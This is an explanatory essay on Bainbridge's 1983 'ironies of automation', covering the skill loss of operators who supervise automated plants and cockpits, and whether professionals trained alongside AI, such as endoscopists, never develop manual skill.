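# The ironies of automation and professionals who never did the work by hand

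## What did Bainbridge argue in 1983?

In a short article, *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating most of a job can make the remaining human work harder. Lisanne Bainbridge was a British psychologist who studied the people who run industrial plants. When a machine takes over most of a job, a person stays on to watch it and to step in when it fails. That person is left with the tasks nobody could automate, and loses the daily practice that used to prepare people for them. These problems are now known as the "ironies of automation". People now also apply the argument to airline cockpits, to offices where AI drafts text and writes code, and to professionals who started after their work was automated and have never done it by hand.

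Manual work is doing a task oneself, without an automated system producing the action or the answer. A supervisor is a person whose job is to watch, check or correct an automated system. A takeover is the moment when a supervisor stops watching and does the task, usually because the system has failed.

Bainbridge first presented the article at a conference on human-machine systems in Baden-Baden, West Germany, in September 1982, and the control-engineering journal *Automatica* published the five-page paper the next year. She reports no experiment of her own and reasons from other people's studies, her earlier research and plants she knew. In a 2017 tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Barry Strauch recounts that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station had led managers, designers and regulators to call for the removal of fallible operators from such systems. Wiener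 and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, had already questioned whether automation can eliminate human error in airliners. Strauch names the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who sorted operators' behaviour into skill, rules and knowledge, as perhaps the strongest influence on the paper. Bainbridge cites Rasmussen but has rejected that account, and traces her ideas to her own doctoral research.

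By November 2016, Google Scholar listed 1,800 works that cited Bainbridge and 564 that cited Wiener and Curry. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues applied her argument to aviation, financial trading and cloud computing in *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?* (2012).

### The operator's job before and after

Bainbridge drew most of her examples from the process industries, which make electricity, steel, paper or petrol using heat, pressure and chemical change. For a long time, the people running these processes worked beside them. Kluge (2014), in *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, begins with fire, whose tenders sensed its state directly and added wood of the right size at the right time. Papermakers on early machines listened to the boiler, watched the tension of the moving sheet and felt the paper for moisture.

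In the 1960s some paper machines still had no automatic control. *The interaction between human and automatic control* (Attwood, 1969) describes three mills where an operator called the machineman set the weight of the paper with a valve that controlled how much pulp flowed onto the machine. At the end of each reel, about every half hour, a colleague weighed five samples and passed on the figures.

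According to Kluge, Nazir and Manca (2014), in *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs of Field and Control Room Operators*, chemical plants began using automatic control algorithms in the 1960s and networked digital control in the 1970s. Operators moved indoors. Kluge writes that a visitor to a control room today first notices the quiet. Operators sit before three or four screens that show pipes, valves and numbers, talk in low voices and now and then change a value. Often that value is a set point, the level at which a variable should stay. For example, an operator enters the desired furnace temperature, and automatic loops supply the energy needed to maintain it. Casters in a steelworks may still see the molten metal through a window, but operators of a nuclear reactor know the process only through instruments.

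Operators therefore spend much of a shift watching, but they must also notice faults, find their causes, choose a response and telephone colleagues in the plant. So many parts of a nuclear station depend on one another that a single severe failure can change the state of 500 warning indicators in the first minute and more than 800 within two minutes.

### What the designer leaves behind

Bainbridge begins with the designer, who may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so try to remove the operator from the system. She replies that designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. She gives no figures for this, explaining that people who had collected such data were reluctant to publish them because the numbers are hard to interpret.

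Bainbridge's larger point was that designers can automate only the tasks somebody knows how to specify. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks, for which the designer may have provided little support. A plant's normal running and shutdown may be automatic, for example, while people still handle the start-up and anything abnormal. The operator must also monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, either call someone more experienced or take over.

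### Taking over

An operator who takes over needs manual control skill to steady the process and diagnostic skill to work out what has gone wrong. Bainbridge illustrates manual skill with the step change, in which an operator moves a process from one steady level to another. Studies had found that experienced operators make very few adjustments and bring the process smoothly to its new level, while inexperienced operators make it swing above and below the target. The difference lies in gain (how far the output moves for a given movement of the control) and timing, including knowing when to wait.

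Attwood's paper machines show why it is hard to wait for a change to take effect. After the machineman moved the valve, the weight of the paper didn't change for about three minutes, and then took about another twenty to move two-thirds of the way to its new value. One night the schedule called for the weight to drop from 22.9 pounds, in the trade's measure, to 21.3. Just after the ten o'clock shift change, the machineman closed the valve a good way. The next sample weighed 22.6 because most of the change had yet to appear, so he closed the valve further. Half an hour later the sample weighed exactly 21.3, and he left the valve alone. The next sample weighed 20.2, so he opened the valve, and the one after that weighed 22.1, so he closed it again. The swings continued until four in the morning, when the valve was back exactly where he had first set it. Attwood concluded that the weight would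 not have oscillated if the machineman had left the valve there.

Attwood then reproduced the difficulty in a laboratory with tap water, an electric kettle and eighteen feet of insulated copper pipe. Volunteers turned a dial that set the kettle's voltage, read a thermometer at the far end of the pipe, and tried to change the water's temperature, for example from 40°C to 55°C. One of the better volunteers made wild adjustments throughout the first trial and never got the temperature under control, then took 70 minutes to do so on the second. When Attwood allowed a fresh group to touch the dial only once every five minutes, most of them settled the temperature even on their first attempt, so a good part of the skill must lie in waiting between adjustments.

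These results complicate Bainbridge's contrast between experienced and inexperienced operators. Attwood's machinemen worked by hand every shift, yet one still produced a textbook oscillation. They all knew that the valve acted with a delay, but none understood what kind. Each had a rough mental table of how far to turn the valve for a given change in weight, and the tables differed. Manual work does not guarantee the skill Bainbridge describes, at least when results arrive late and half an hour apart.

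She then argues that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially gain (how strongly to adjust a control) and timing. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one", and may make the process oscillate when taking over. An expert can act open-loop, using knowledge of the process to make the right adjustment without waiting to see its effect. The rusty operator has to wait for feedback, and then cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own misjudged adjustment a few minutes earlier. Correcting those misjudgements adds to the workload. By the time an operator takes over, something has probably gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average.

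Bainbridge cites no study for the claim that control skill fades, and the evidence then available was thin. Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators had named lost flying skill as a contributing factor. They relied on airline trainers' reports of noticeable skill losses among pilots who used automatic equipment heavily, and on their own observation that many crew members regularly switched off the autopilot to keep in practice.

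Operators lose the ability to diagnose faults for a different reason. To deal with an unfamiliar fault, an operator must devise a strategy, which takes a good knowledge of how the process behaves. People retrieve knowledge from long-term memory efficiently only if they use it often, and Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject in which her readers once passed an exam. This knowledge also develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked, so classroom theory without practical exercises will mostly be neither understood nor remembered. She mentions, in a single sentence, a concern that the first supervisors were relying on skills they had gained from manual work, which later generations could not be expected to have.

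### The picture in the operator's head

Even an operator whose skills are intact lacks a current picture of the process at the moment of takeover. Bainbridge calls this picture working storage, and operators build it up while controlling the process. It is more than a list of readings because it includes the operator's conclusions, such as what the process will probably do next and how to respond.

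The idea came from Bainbridge's earlier research for *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* (1974), which studied the thinking of operators who controlled the power supply to electric steel furnaces. Operators need time to build up working storage, their mental picture of the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must suddenly act has not had that time and has to decide with minimal information.

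Among the accidents Strauch discusses, one on a cruise ship illustrates Bainbridge's argument well. The captain and his deputy had turned on an automatic navigation system with the wrong setting for the sea conditions. When the ship began to wander, they widened the limits on its steering, which made the problem worse. They then handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. Within minutes the turns grew sharper. The second mate switched the system off and steered by hand, as operators learn to do when automation behaves strangely, but the ship swung harder each way until it leaned 24 degrees. Of the 4,454 people on board, 298 were injured.

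Strauch thinks the accident almost exactly matches Bainbridge's prediction that a person who takes over may set the process oscillating. The accident is stronger evidence for her point about working storage than for her point about fading skill. The second mate did not know what his superiors had entered, so he could not have understood why the ship was turning, however well he steered. Investigators also blamed the crew's poor training in such navigation systems. Strauch chose his cases because they fit Bainbridge's argument, so they don't show how often a takeover goes well.

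### Watching for what almost never happens

Bainbridge argued that people cannot reliably watch for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. She drew on wartime and post-war research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare signals, particularly the work of the psychologist Norman Mackworth. She concluded from this research that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens.

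Bainbridge argued that a broken alarm may go unnoticed because an operator will not watch an automatic system closely after it has worked acceptably for a long time. Plants tried to force attention by making operators write readings in a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She conceded that manual operators also pay little attention to variables they are not using to control the process.

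A working alarm also does not ensure that anyone responds. Wiener and Curry describe an Eastern Airlines jet that was approaching Miami on a clear night in December 1972 when a landing-gear light failed to come on. While the crew tried to fix the bulb, the autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow descent. The cockpit recorder picked up a chime warning that the plane had left its altitude, but the crew did not notice it and flew into the ground. Boredom cannot explain this case, since the crew were busy with the light.

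Automation can also hide the fault its supervisor is looking for. A controller that keeps correcting for a disturbance keeps the readings normal, so the supervisor may not see the trend until it is too late to control. Strauch describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course by steering harder and harder against the uneven thrust until it reached its limit and switched itself off, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The crew regained control only after the force of the dive pulled the landing gear out, which slowed the plane.

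Even a supervisor who never tired would need to know what proper operation looks like to judge whether a system is working properly. In a batch process, where temperatures and pressures should follow a set path over several hours, this takes special training or special displays. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) restate Bainbridge's argument, saying that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at and would be useless if they had to take over.

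Bainbridge also argues that if people can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than they can, weigh more factors and apply the criteria more exactly. A human supervisor therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge at some higher level whether its decisions look "acceptable". But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree. She concludes that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". Her reasoning covers decisions checked in real time, and it applies less to a supervisor who can wait and look at the result.

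She also argued that such a job is very boring but carries great responsibility, and that it gives the person doing it no chance to acquire or keep the abilities the responsibility requires. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

### Why "ironies"

Bainbridge opens the article by defining irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". Designers automate to depend less on the operator, but the more advanced the system, the more may depend on what the operator does in a rare emergency. Operators get little practice on a system that rarely needs their help, so the most successful automation may need the greatest spending on training. She found the same reversal in pay, where workers whose jobs had been reduced to monitoring insisted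 on high wages as the last symbol of a status the work no longer justified.

Bainbridge wrote that automation "may expand rather than eliminate" problems with the operator. Her claim is milder than the meaning Hollnagel and Dekker give "irony", which is a solution that makes the problem worse. She gave the second half of the article to remedies that keep the automation in place. She also described the difficulty as a paradox, in which automating a process gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process can do.

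## Why would someone who never learned differ from someone who forgot?

Bainbridge discussed later generations of operators in a single sentence, at the end of a paragraph about operators' knowledge of how a process behaves. She reported "some concern" that the automated systems of her day, which former manual operators monitored, were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". This generational prediction is that supervisors who never did the manual work will lack skills that the first supervisors brought with them. She did not say whose concern it was, and she cited no study for it.

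An operator who works out alone how to run a plant forms beliefs about what the process might do and uses them to think of things to try. Bainbridge argued that this knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so operators do not retain theory taught only in a classroom. She also suspected that operators may learn little about how the process works from a display so clear that they take it in without thinking.

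A former manual operator had the knowledge and let it lapse, while a newcomer never did the work that teaches it. In Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila made a similar prediction about programmers, accountants and lawyers who start out with AI and get no hands-on experience.

### Three names for a missing skill

Bainbridge used "deskilled" for jobs reduced to monitoring and for the workers in them, mostly with status and pay in mind. Medical writers now use it for a loss of ability. Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol, two American physicians, listed it with two related terms in *The Lancet* in October 2025 (quoted in Pakenham-Walsh, 2025). Deskilling is a loss of skills, mis-skilling is the adoption of errors or bias from AI, and never-skilling is a failure to achieve competence. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston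 hospital, also used "never-skilling" in The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* (2025).

Ke and colleagues gave fuller definitions of three terms in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, and Quinn (2026) applied them to dentistry in *AI In Dental Education*. In deskilling, long reliance on AI erodes an experienced clinician's existing competence. In never-skilling, a trainee fails to develop basic competence because AI does too much of the reasoning. In mis-skilling, someone learns flawed reasoning by uncritically accepting wrong or biased AI output, which can happen at any stage of training.

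Software that marks likely decay on dental X-rays could cause deskilling, never-skilling or mis-skilling. A dentist who read X-rays unaided for twenty years and now misses early decay when the software is down has been deskilled. A graduate who has only seen marked X-rays and cannot find decay without the marks is a case of never-skilling. A dentist who has learned from the software's false alarms to treat a harmless shadow as decay is a case of mis-skilling, and has to unlearn that error as well as learn to read the shadow correctly. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) traces the difference to the mental pattern by which a doctor recognises a disease, which may fade, never form or become inaccurate.

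The evidence for the three is uneven. According to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, Ke and colleagues acknowledge that there is no direct evidence of never-skilling in medical training. They rely on learning theory and early results from other fields, such as a trial with software developers who had to learn an unfamiliar library. There are at least measurements of deskilling in practising doctors.

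### Experts who had AI for three months

The best-known measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used this rate to study 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen during the examination, and from then on they used it on some days and not on others.

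The researchers measured the doctors' unaided performance by comparing examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after it arrived, while the doctors got used to it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four clinics, and after adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 30% lower. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

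The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and three months is a short time to lose such an old skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that they might only have changed their habits. He also pointed to the workload. The clinics did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the clinics room for more patients from their waiting lists. Detection rates also fell most at the two clinics where they were highest at the start, perhaps partly because those early rates were high by chance.

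The results from the days with AI lend some weight to these doubts. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations on those days, compared with 28.4% earlier without AI. Yet an earlier trial of the same software had raised detection by about a fifth. Either the doctors' unaided performance had fallen a lot, or something else in the second period lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation. They add that randomised trials may have made AI look better than it is, because doctors in the comparison groups were already used to it.

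In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the fall but called it "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and focus on others, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel wall. On this view, the fall becomes dangerous only if hospitals keep no reserve of the unaided skill. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the study along with eight others on AI in diagnosis and concluded that nobody has established how large or lasting such effects are.

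Later work has been more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations at the start and 27.2% at the end. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then to 36.3% without it. Neither group's change from start to finish was statistically significant after adjustment. Okumura and colleagues followed one Japanese centre for three years and, according to the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, found no decline in performance in examinations without AI, though developers of the software were on the research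 team.

None of these studies included people who never learned. Every doctor in the Polish study had finished training and done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and even the "inexperienced" Norwegians had done at least 100 before the study began. *The New York Times* asked what would happen to students if three months could erode experts' skills. Students would not necessarily fare worse. The experts may have searched less carefully because they had come to expect a mark on the screen, whereas a trainee does not yet know where to look, and the marks might either teach this or remove the need to learn it.

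The Polish doctors' decline was measured against their own earlier scores, but people who never learned have no such scores. To find out whether they differ, researchers would have to train one group of newcomers with the software and another without it, then test both unaided. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pools five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, found that trainees and less-experienced doctors detect more adenomas with AI. It identifies their later performance without AI as the priority question for future research.

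### Getting a skill back

Relearning a skill usually takes less time than learning it for the first time. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, tested this on himself in the 1880s. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and timed himself as he learned them again. After a month, relearning a list still took him about a fifth less time than learning it had. Running a paper machine is very different from memorising syllables, and how much time a rusty operator saves will depend on the skill and the length of the gap.

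Pedersen and colleagues suggest that recovery of lost skill may explain why their results differed from the Polish team's. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured them, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any skill the Norwegians lost might have returned by then. But the Norwegian team did not test its doctors without AI during the months they were using it, so its figures fit a temporary loss and no loss equally well.

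If relearning is quick, a former manual operator needs a refresher course, while a newcomer needs an apprenticeship and someone able to teach them. This difference matters more when a system is down for weeks and former operators can recover much of their skill on the job than in a four-minute emergency, when nobody has time to relearn anything.

A former practitioner may also keep a sense of what a good answer looks like. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, argue that an experienced surgeon can treat AI advice as a second opinion and test it against a framework built over years, whereas a trainee may take the advice as the framework. They imagine a junior surgeon treating a complex fracture with an AI system that both classifies the break and recommends how to fix it. The junior may become very good at checking answers but never learn to produce one.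 Their article is an editorial and includes no measurements of trainees to support this contrast.

### The argument in five premises

Bainbridge did not set out the generational prediction step by step. It needs five premises:

1. Someone must still step in when the automated system fails, or judge whether its output is right.
2. Stepping in or judging takes the skill of doing the work.
3. That skill forms only through practice with feedback.
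4. The automated job gives no such practice.
5. Nothing else supplies it.

If all these premises hold, people who start after automation will lack a skill that their job still requires. None of the premises involves forgetting, so the prediction could be true even if skills never faded. The Polish colonoscopy results, whatever they turn out to mean, neither support nor weaken it.

Any of the premises can fail in a particular workplace. Nobody has to step in if the system can safely stop by itself, and Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. Judging an answer sometimes takes less skill than producing it. For example, a pupil who cannot solve an equation can still check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation.

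The need for practice with feedback has the best support in general research on learning, but practice alone isn't always enough. One of Attwood's machinemen, who adjusted their valve on every shift, still made the weight of the paper swing all night because he saw each result too late to learn from it. Where manual work gave such poor feedback, the first supervisors may have brought less skill from it than the prediction assumes, so successors who never did that work would be missing less.

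Whether the automated job gives any practice depends largely on how often the automation fails. Bainbridge remarked that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience controlling the process and thinking about it. The prediction therefore applies most strongly to very reliable systems, whose supervisors almost never have to intervene.

The last premise is the weakest, because it depends on what employers and schools choose to provide. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, and Ke and colleagues want medical trainees to build competence without AI before they work with it. AI might even supply the practice. Nan Liu, a co-author of the *Nature Medicine* paper, told JMIR, a digital medicine journal, that AI can give students instant feedback and far more cases than any single hospital could.

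### Why the effect would arrive late

Suppose an organisation automates its work all at once, careers there last 40 years, and the staff are spread evenly across the ages. Each year, one in forty retires and a newcomer who has known only the automated job replaces them. After 10 years, 75% of the staff have done the work by hand. That share falls to 50% after 20 years, 25% after 30 and zero after 40.

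A workforce loses manual experience faster than it loses people, because those who did the work longest retire first. When the work is automated, the average employee has done it by hand for 20 years. Twenty years later, half of those employees remain, but they all joined in the two decades before automation and average only 10 years of manual work, so three-quarters of the total manual experience is gone.

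| Years since automation | Share of staff who once did the work by hand | Their average years of manual work | Chance that a random crew of three includes one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 | 100% |
| 10 | 75% | 15 | 98% |
| 20 | 50% | 10 | 88% |
| 30 | 25% | 5 | 58% |
| 40 | 0% | none | 0% |

Teamwork can hide the shortage of manual experience for a long time. Twenty years after the work was automated, a newcomer who needs help on a crew of three still has a 75% chance that at least one of the other two once did it by hand. But the crew then depends on someone who hasn't done it for 20 years and may have forgotten how.

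Real workplaces will not follow the table exactly. People leave in mid-career, and a firm that grows quickly fills up with newcomers sooner. A firm that stops hiring keeps a high share of people who once did the work by hand for longer, but only because it is training no successors.

A good safety record in the first 10 or 20 years after automation is therefore weak evidence against the generational prediction, because most supervisors in those years once did the work themselves. Chemical plants that automated in the 1970s have now been automated for more than 40 years. The Polish clinics introduced their software only in late 2021, so by the same arithmetic seven in eight of their doctors today would still have learned to find adenomas without it.

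## Does running a process by hand make someone a better monitor of it?

The generational prediction assumes that manual work teaches something that watching a machine does not. Psychologists have tested part of this idea since the 1960s, usually by asking volunteers to notice when a simulated machine starts to behave differently. Most of their experiments compare people who are currently controlling the machine with people who are watching it. Those results can help an airline decide when pilots should switch off the autopilot, but testing the prediction requires comparing watchers who have controlled the machine before with watchers who never have. Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens, psychologists at the University of Illinois, made that comparison in the late 1970s.

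### A change felt through the hand

Earlier results conflicted. One researcher had found that watchers took two to five times as long as controllers to notice a change, and another had found watchers quicker. In *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, Wickens and Kessel (1977) investigated why, using five students from basic flying courses. Each student used a stick to keep a cursor on a target that wandered across a small screen, while random disturbances, rather like gusts of wind, pushed the cursor about.

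Every so often the computer changed how the cursor responded to the stick. Normally the stick mostly controlled the cursor's speed, with a weight of 0.3 on acceleration. After a change the weight jumped to 0.9, so the cursor was slow to start and stop, and the student had to steer well ahead of it. Students pulled a trigger when they noticed a change. If a student didn't pull it within six seconds, the cursor went back to normal. In half the trials an autopilot steered and the student only watched for changes. The researchers adjusted the autopilot's delay until it tracked about as well as that student.

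The students noticed changes in how the cursor behaved faster when they were steering it. Wickens and Kessel attributed this to what the students felt in their hands. Within a second or two of a change, their hand movements quickened as they adapted, and they could feel the difference. When they were only watching, they had to wait for the error on the screen to grow.

Steering also made some changes harder to detect. When students did not feel a change at once, they could correct for it without noticing, which kept the error small and made the change harder to see. Partly for this reason, the five students caught an average of 48% of the changes while steering and 69% while watching, on trials without a second task. Wickens and Kessel describe steering as only slightly less accurate because their measure also counts false alarms, which were a little less common while steering.

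All five students both steered the cursor and watched it, so while watching they could use whatever they had learned by steering. Wickens and Kessel suspected that this had narrowed the gap, and planned an experiment that separated the two kinds of training.

### Changing places after three days

In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, Kessel and Wickens (1982) trained 18 students on a similar task, some by steering and some by watching, and then switched most of them. They had described the design and statistics in an earlier conference paper, *The Internal Model*. The experiment ran for six consecutive days in two blocks of three. Each block began with a day of practice on both the normal and the changed cursor. On each of the other two days, the students did 15 trials of two and a half minutes, with about five changes per trial.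 In two-thirds of these trials, they also had to keep a second, unstable cursor centred with the left hand.

| Group | Days 1–3 | Days 4–6 | Spotting changes in days 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steered | Watched | Better than people watching for the first time |
| 2 | Watched | Steered | No reliable difference from people steering for the first time |
| 3 | Watched | Watched | No better than people watching for the first time |

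In the first block, the students who steered were faster and more accurate than those who watched. The gap was roughly five times as wide as in the earlier experiment. It grew entirely because the steerers, who no longer had to switch back and forth, did better, while the watchers did about as well as before.

In the second block, students who had steered for three days were better at watching than people new to the task. Students who had watched for three days gained nothing from watching for three more. Students who moved from watching to steering had an advantage on their first scored day, but it was gone by the second. Kessel and Wickens concluded that skill carried over from controlling to monitoring, but hardly at all from monitoring to controlling.

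When the first group watched, their stick no longer did anything, so they cannot have been feeling the changes through the hand. Kessel and Wickens argue that steering had given them a better internal model, a mental picture of how the system responds to what someone does to it. A person who steers can compare the cursor's movement with their own input, while a watcher cannot easily tell whether the autopilot or the disturbance moved it. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on detecting failures, describes a follow-up in which Kessel and Wickens removed the resistance from the joystick, expecting detection to get worse. It did not, so it is still unclear how much the feel of the control matters.

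This is the most direct laboratory evidence for the generational prediction, but it is limited. Each group had only six students. The reported test compares group 1 with first-time watchers, so the claim that group 1 gained more than general familiarity with the equipment depends on group 3's failure to improve. The test also included only the trials without a second task.

The students who steered in this experiment had only a day of practice and 75 minutes of scored steering, whereas a papermaker who moved to a control room brought years of manual experience. The students also began monitoring the day after they stopped steering. A plant supervisor may have last run the process by hand twenty years ago, and nobody tested whether the benefit lasts even a month. The experiment may also understate how much people can learn by watching, since group 3 had only six days to do so. A supervisor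 has decades, and might slowly pick up what a steerer learns in an afternoon.

The students also knew that a change was coming about every thirty seconds, and they earned more for catching it. They therefore did not face the problem of staying alert for a fault that almost never happens, which concerned Bainbridge. The experiment supports one part of the prediction, that controlling a simple system teaches something about it that watching does not. It does not show how large the effect would be in a refinery.

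### Where the autopilot won

*Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures* (Ephrath and Young, 1981) reports two kinds of experiment, which *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (van den Eijkel, 2023) describes in detail. In the simpler one, the task was to correct an error along a single line. Some volunteers controlled it, some held a stick they believed was working while the screen replayed someone else's error, and some only watched. The volunteers in control noticed a change in about one second, the deceived group took about 1.5 times as long, and the watchers took three to five times as long. Pilots in a cockpit simulator gave the opposite result, with those who were monitoring noticing faster than those who were flying.

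Ephrath and Young then moved to a mock-up of a Boeing cockpit, where pilots flew an instrument approach from 12 miles out to touchdown. The autopilot controlled the aircraft's sideways movement, its vertical movement, both or neither. On some approaches the guidance failed and led the aircraft slowly off course. A sideways failure produced an error of about 1.25 degrees after 100 seconds. Pilots noticed failures sooner when the autopilot was flying the affected axis. All the failures they missed completely were in an axis they were flying by hand. Ephrath and Curry (1977) had published the first results in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*. According to Gawron's review, those results came from 15 professional pilots.

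Differences in workload could explain these conflicting findings. Following one error on a screen leaves plenty of attention for noticing that something is odd, but landing a large jet by hand in gusts doesn't. Ephrath and Curry found that pilots' workload was lowest when they only monitored. The engineer William Rouse, quoted by Gawron, proposed in 1981 that controlling a process helps a person detect a failure if it provides cues that point directly to the failure and leaves enough capacity to use them, and that otherwise it only adds work.

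But workload cannot be the whole explanation. Ephrath and Curry separated the effect of workload from the effect of flying rather than monitoring, and found that workload mattered less. Steering kept its advantage in speed even when Wickens and Kessel tried to overload their students with a second tracking task. Micalizzi (1981), in *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems*, found that watching for failures competes with other perceptual tasks, but not noticeably with tasks that involve responding. So reading other displays should hurt a monitor's performance more than moving another lever.

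Wickens and Kessel had a better explanation, that the two experiments used different kinds of fault. I think this explanation is more useful for judging other workplaces.

In Illinois, the cursor began to respond differently to the hand. In the cockpit, the aircraft handled as it always had and only the guidance drifted, so flying by hand gave the pilots no extra cue they could feel. The pilots were also following a flight director, a marker on the display that shows which way to point the aircraft. The flight director was wrong, so a pilot who followed it perfectly would have flown smoothly off course.

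Micalizzi quotes a rule from Curry and Ephrath that monitors notice failures faster than controllers do when steering takes up a lot of attention, when the controller adapts slowly, or when the signs of failure are faint against the background noise.

Automation frees attention, but people do not always use it to monitor the automated system. Gawron describes an experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues in which volunteers steered, managed fuel and monitored engine gauges at once. Those who did the engine task themselves detected 70% of the malfunctions. When the task was automated, volunteers detected fewer than 40%, and pilots fewer than 60%. In another of the group's experiments, people caught fewer of the automation's failures the more reliable it was.

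*Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) shows how much detecting a problem depends on the cues. In a moving simulator of a small twin-engine aircraft, 20 airline pilots faced two slowly developing problems, each once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. They detected a failing engine about as quickly either way, in an average of 20.4 seconds on autopilot and 20.75 by hand. On autopilot most pilots saw the engine gauge drop, and by hand most felt the aircraft roll and yaw.

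The other problem was ice building up on the aircraft, which no instrument showed directly. Pilots noticed it after 69.8 seconds when flying by hand and 77.7 seconds on autopilot, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. On autopilot, eight of the 20 noticed it only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when flying by hand. Those two had apparently been correcting for the ice without realising it, much as the Illinois students did with their cursor. The control column moved with the autopilot's corrections, and pilots who rested their hands on it noticed the ice 23 seconds earlier on average than those who did not.

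Every pilot in these cockpit studies had learned to fly by hand, so the studies can neither support nor contradict the finding about prior manual experience. They show that a skilled person with good instruments and spare attention can monitor at least as well as they can fly.

### After the automation stops

After noticing that an automated system has failed, an operator still has to take over. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this step in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their volunteers made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends choices, and the researchers varied how much of the decision it took over. When the program failed, people who had left the decisions to it took longer to decide on their own and understood their situation less well. Volunteers who had kept part of the decision were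 less affected. Endsley and Kiris attributed the decline mainly to the shift from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one.

Bainbridge would have recognised this as a loss of working storage. An expert can suffer it within a single session, so it is weak evidence about people who never learned. An experiment on ship's systems is more relevant to them. Gawron reports that Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) gave 30 maritime students one of two aids for diagnosing disturbances. One required students to enter readings from the affected subsystems, and the other did the whole diagnosis automatically. Both gave the same advice, but students with the fully automatic aid took more wrong actions. When the researchers removed both aids, the students who had entered readings approached the problem in a more orderly way.

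These were trainees who differed in how they had practised, so the result fits never-skilling better than deskilling. It also suggests that something less than full manual work can be enough. The students with the interactive aid never diagnosed faults alone during training, but they did have to collect the evidence themselves.

### The pulp mills

Shoshana Zuboff, an American social psychologist, observed the change that these experiments imitate. In the early 1980s she spent time in pulp and paper mills that were moving their operators from the machines to computerised control rooms, which she described in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). Many operators felt cut off from the plant and doubted the numbers on their screens.

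Zuboff called the old ability action-centred skill, because people learned and used it physically, at the place of work, and often could not put it into words. Control-room work required what she called intellective skill, the ability to reason from data about a process one cannot see. She did not consider it a poorer version of the old skill. An operator who developed it could understand connections across the mill that nobody standing beside one machine could see.

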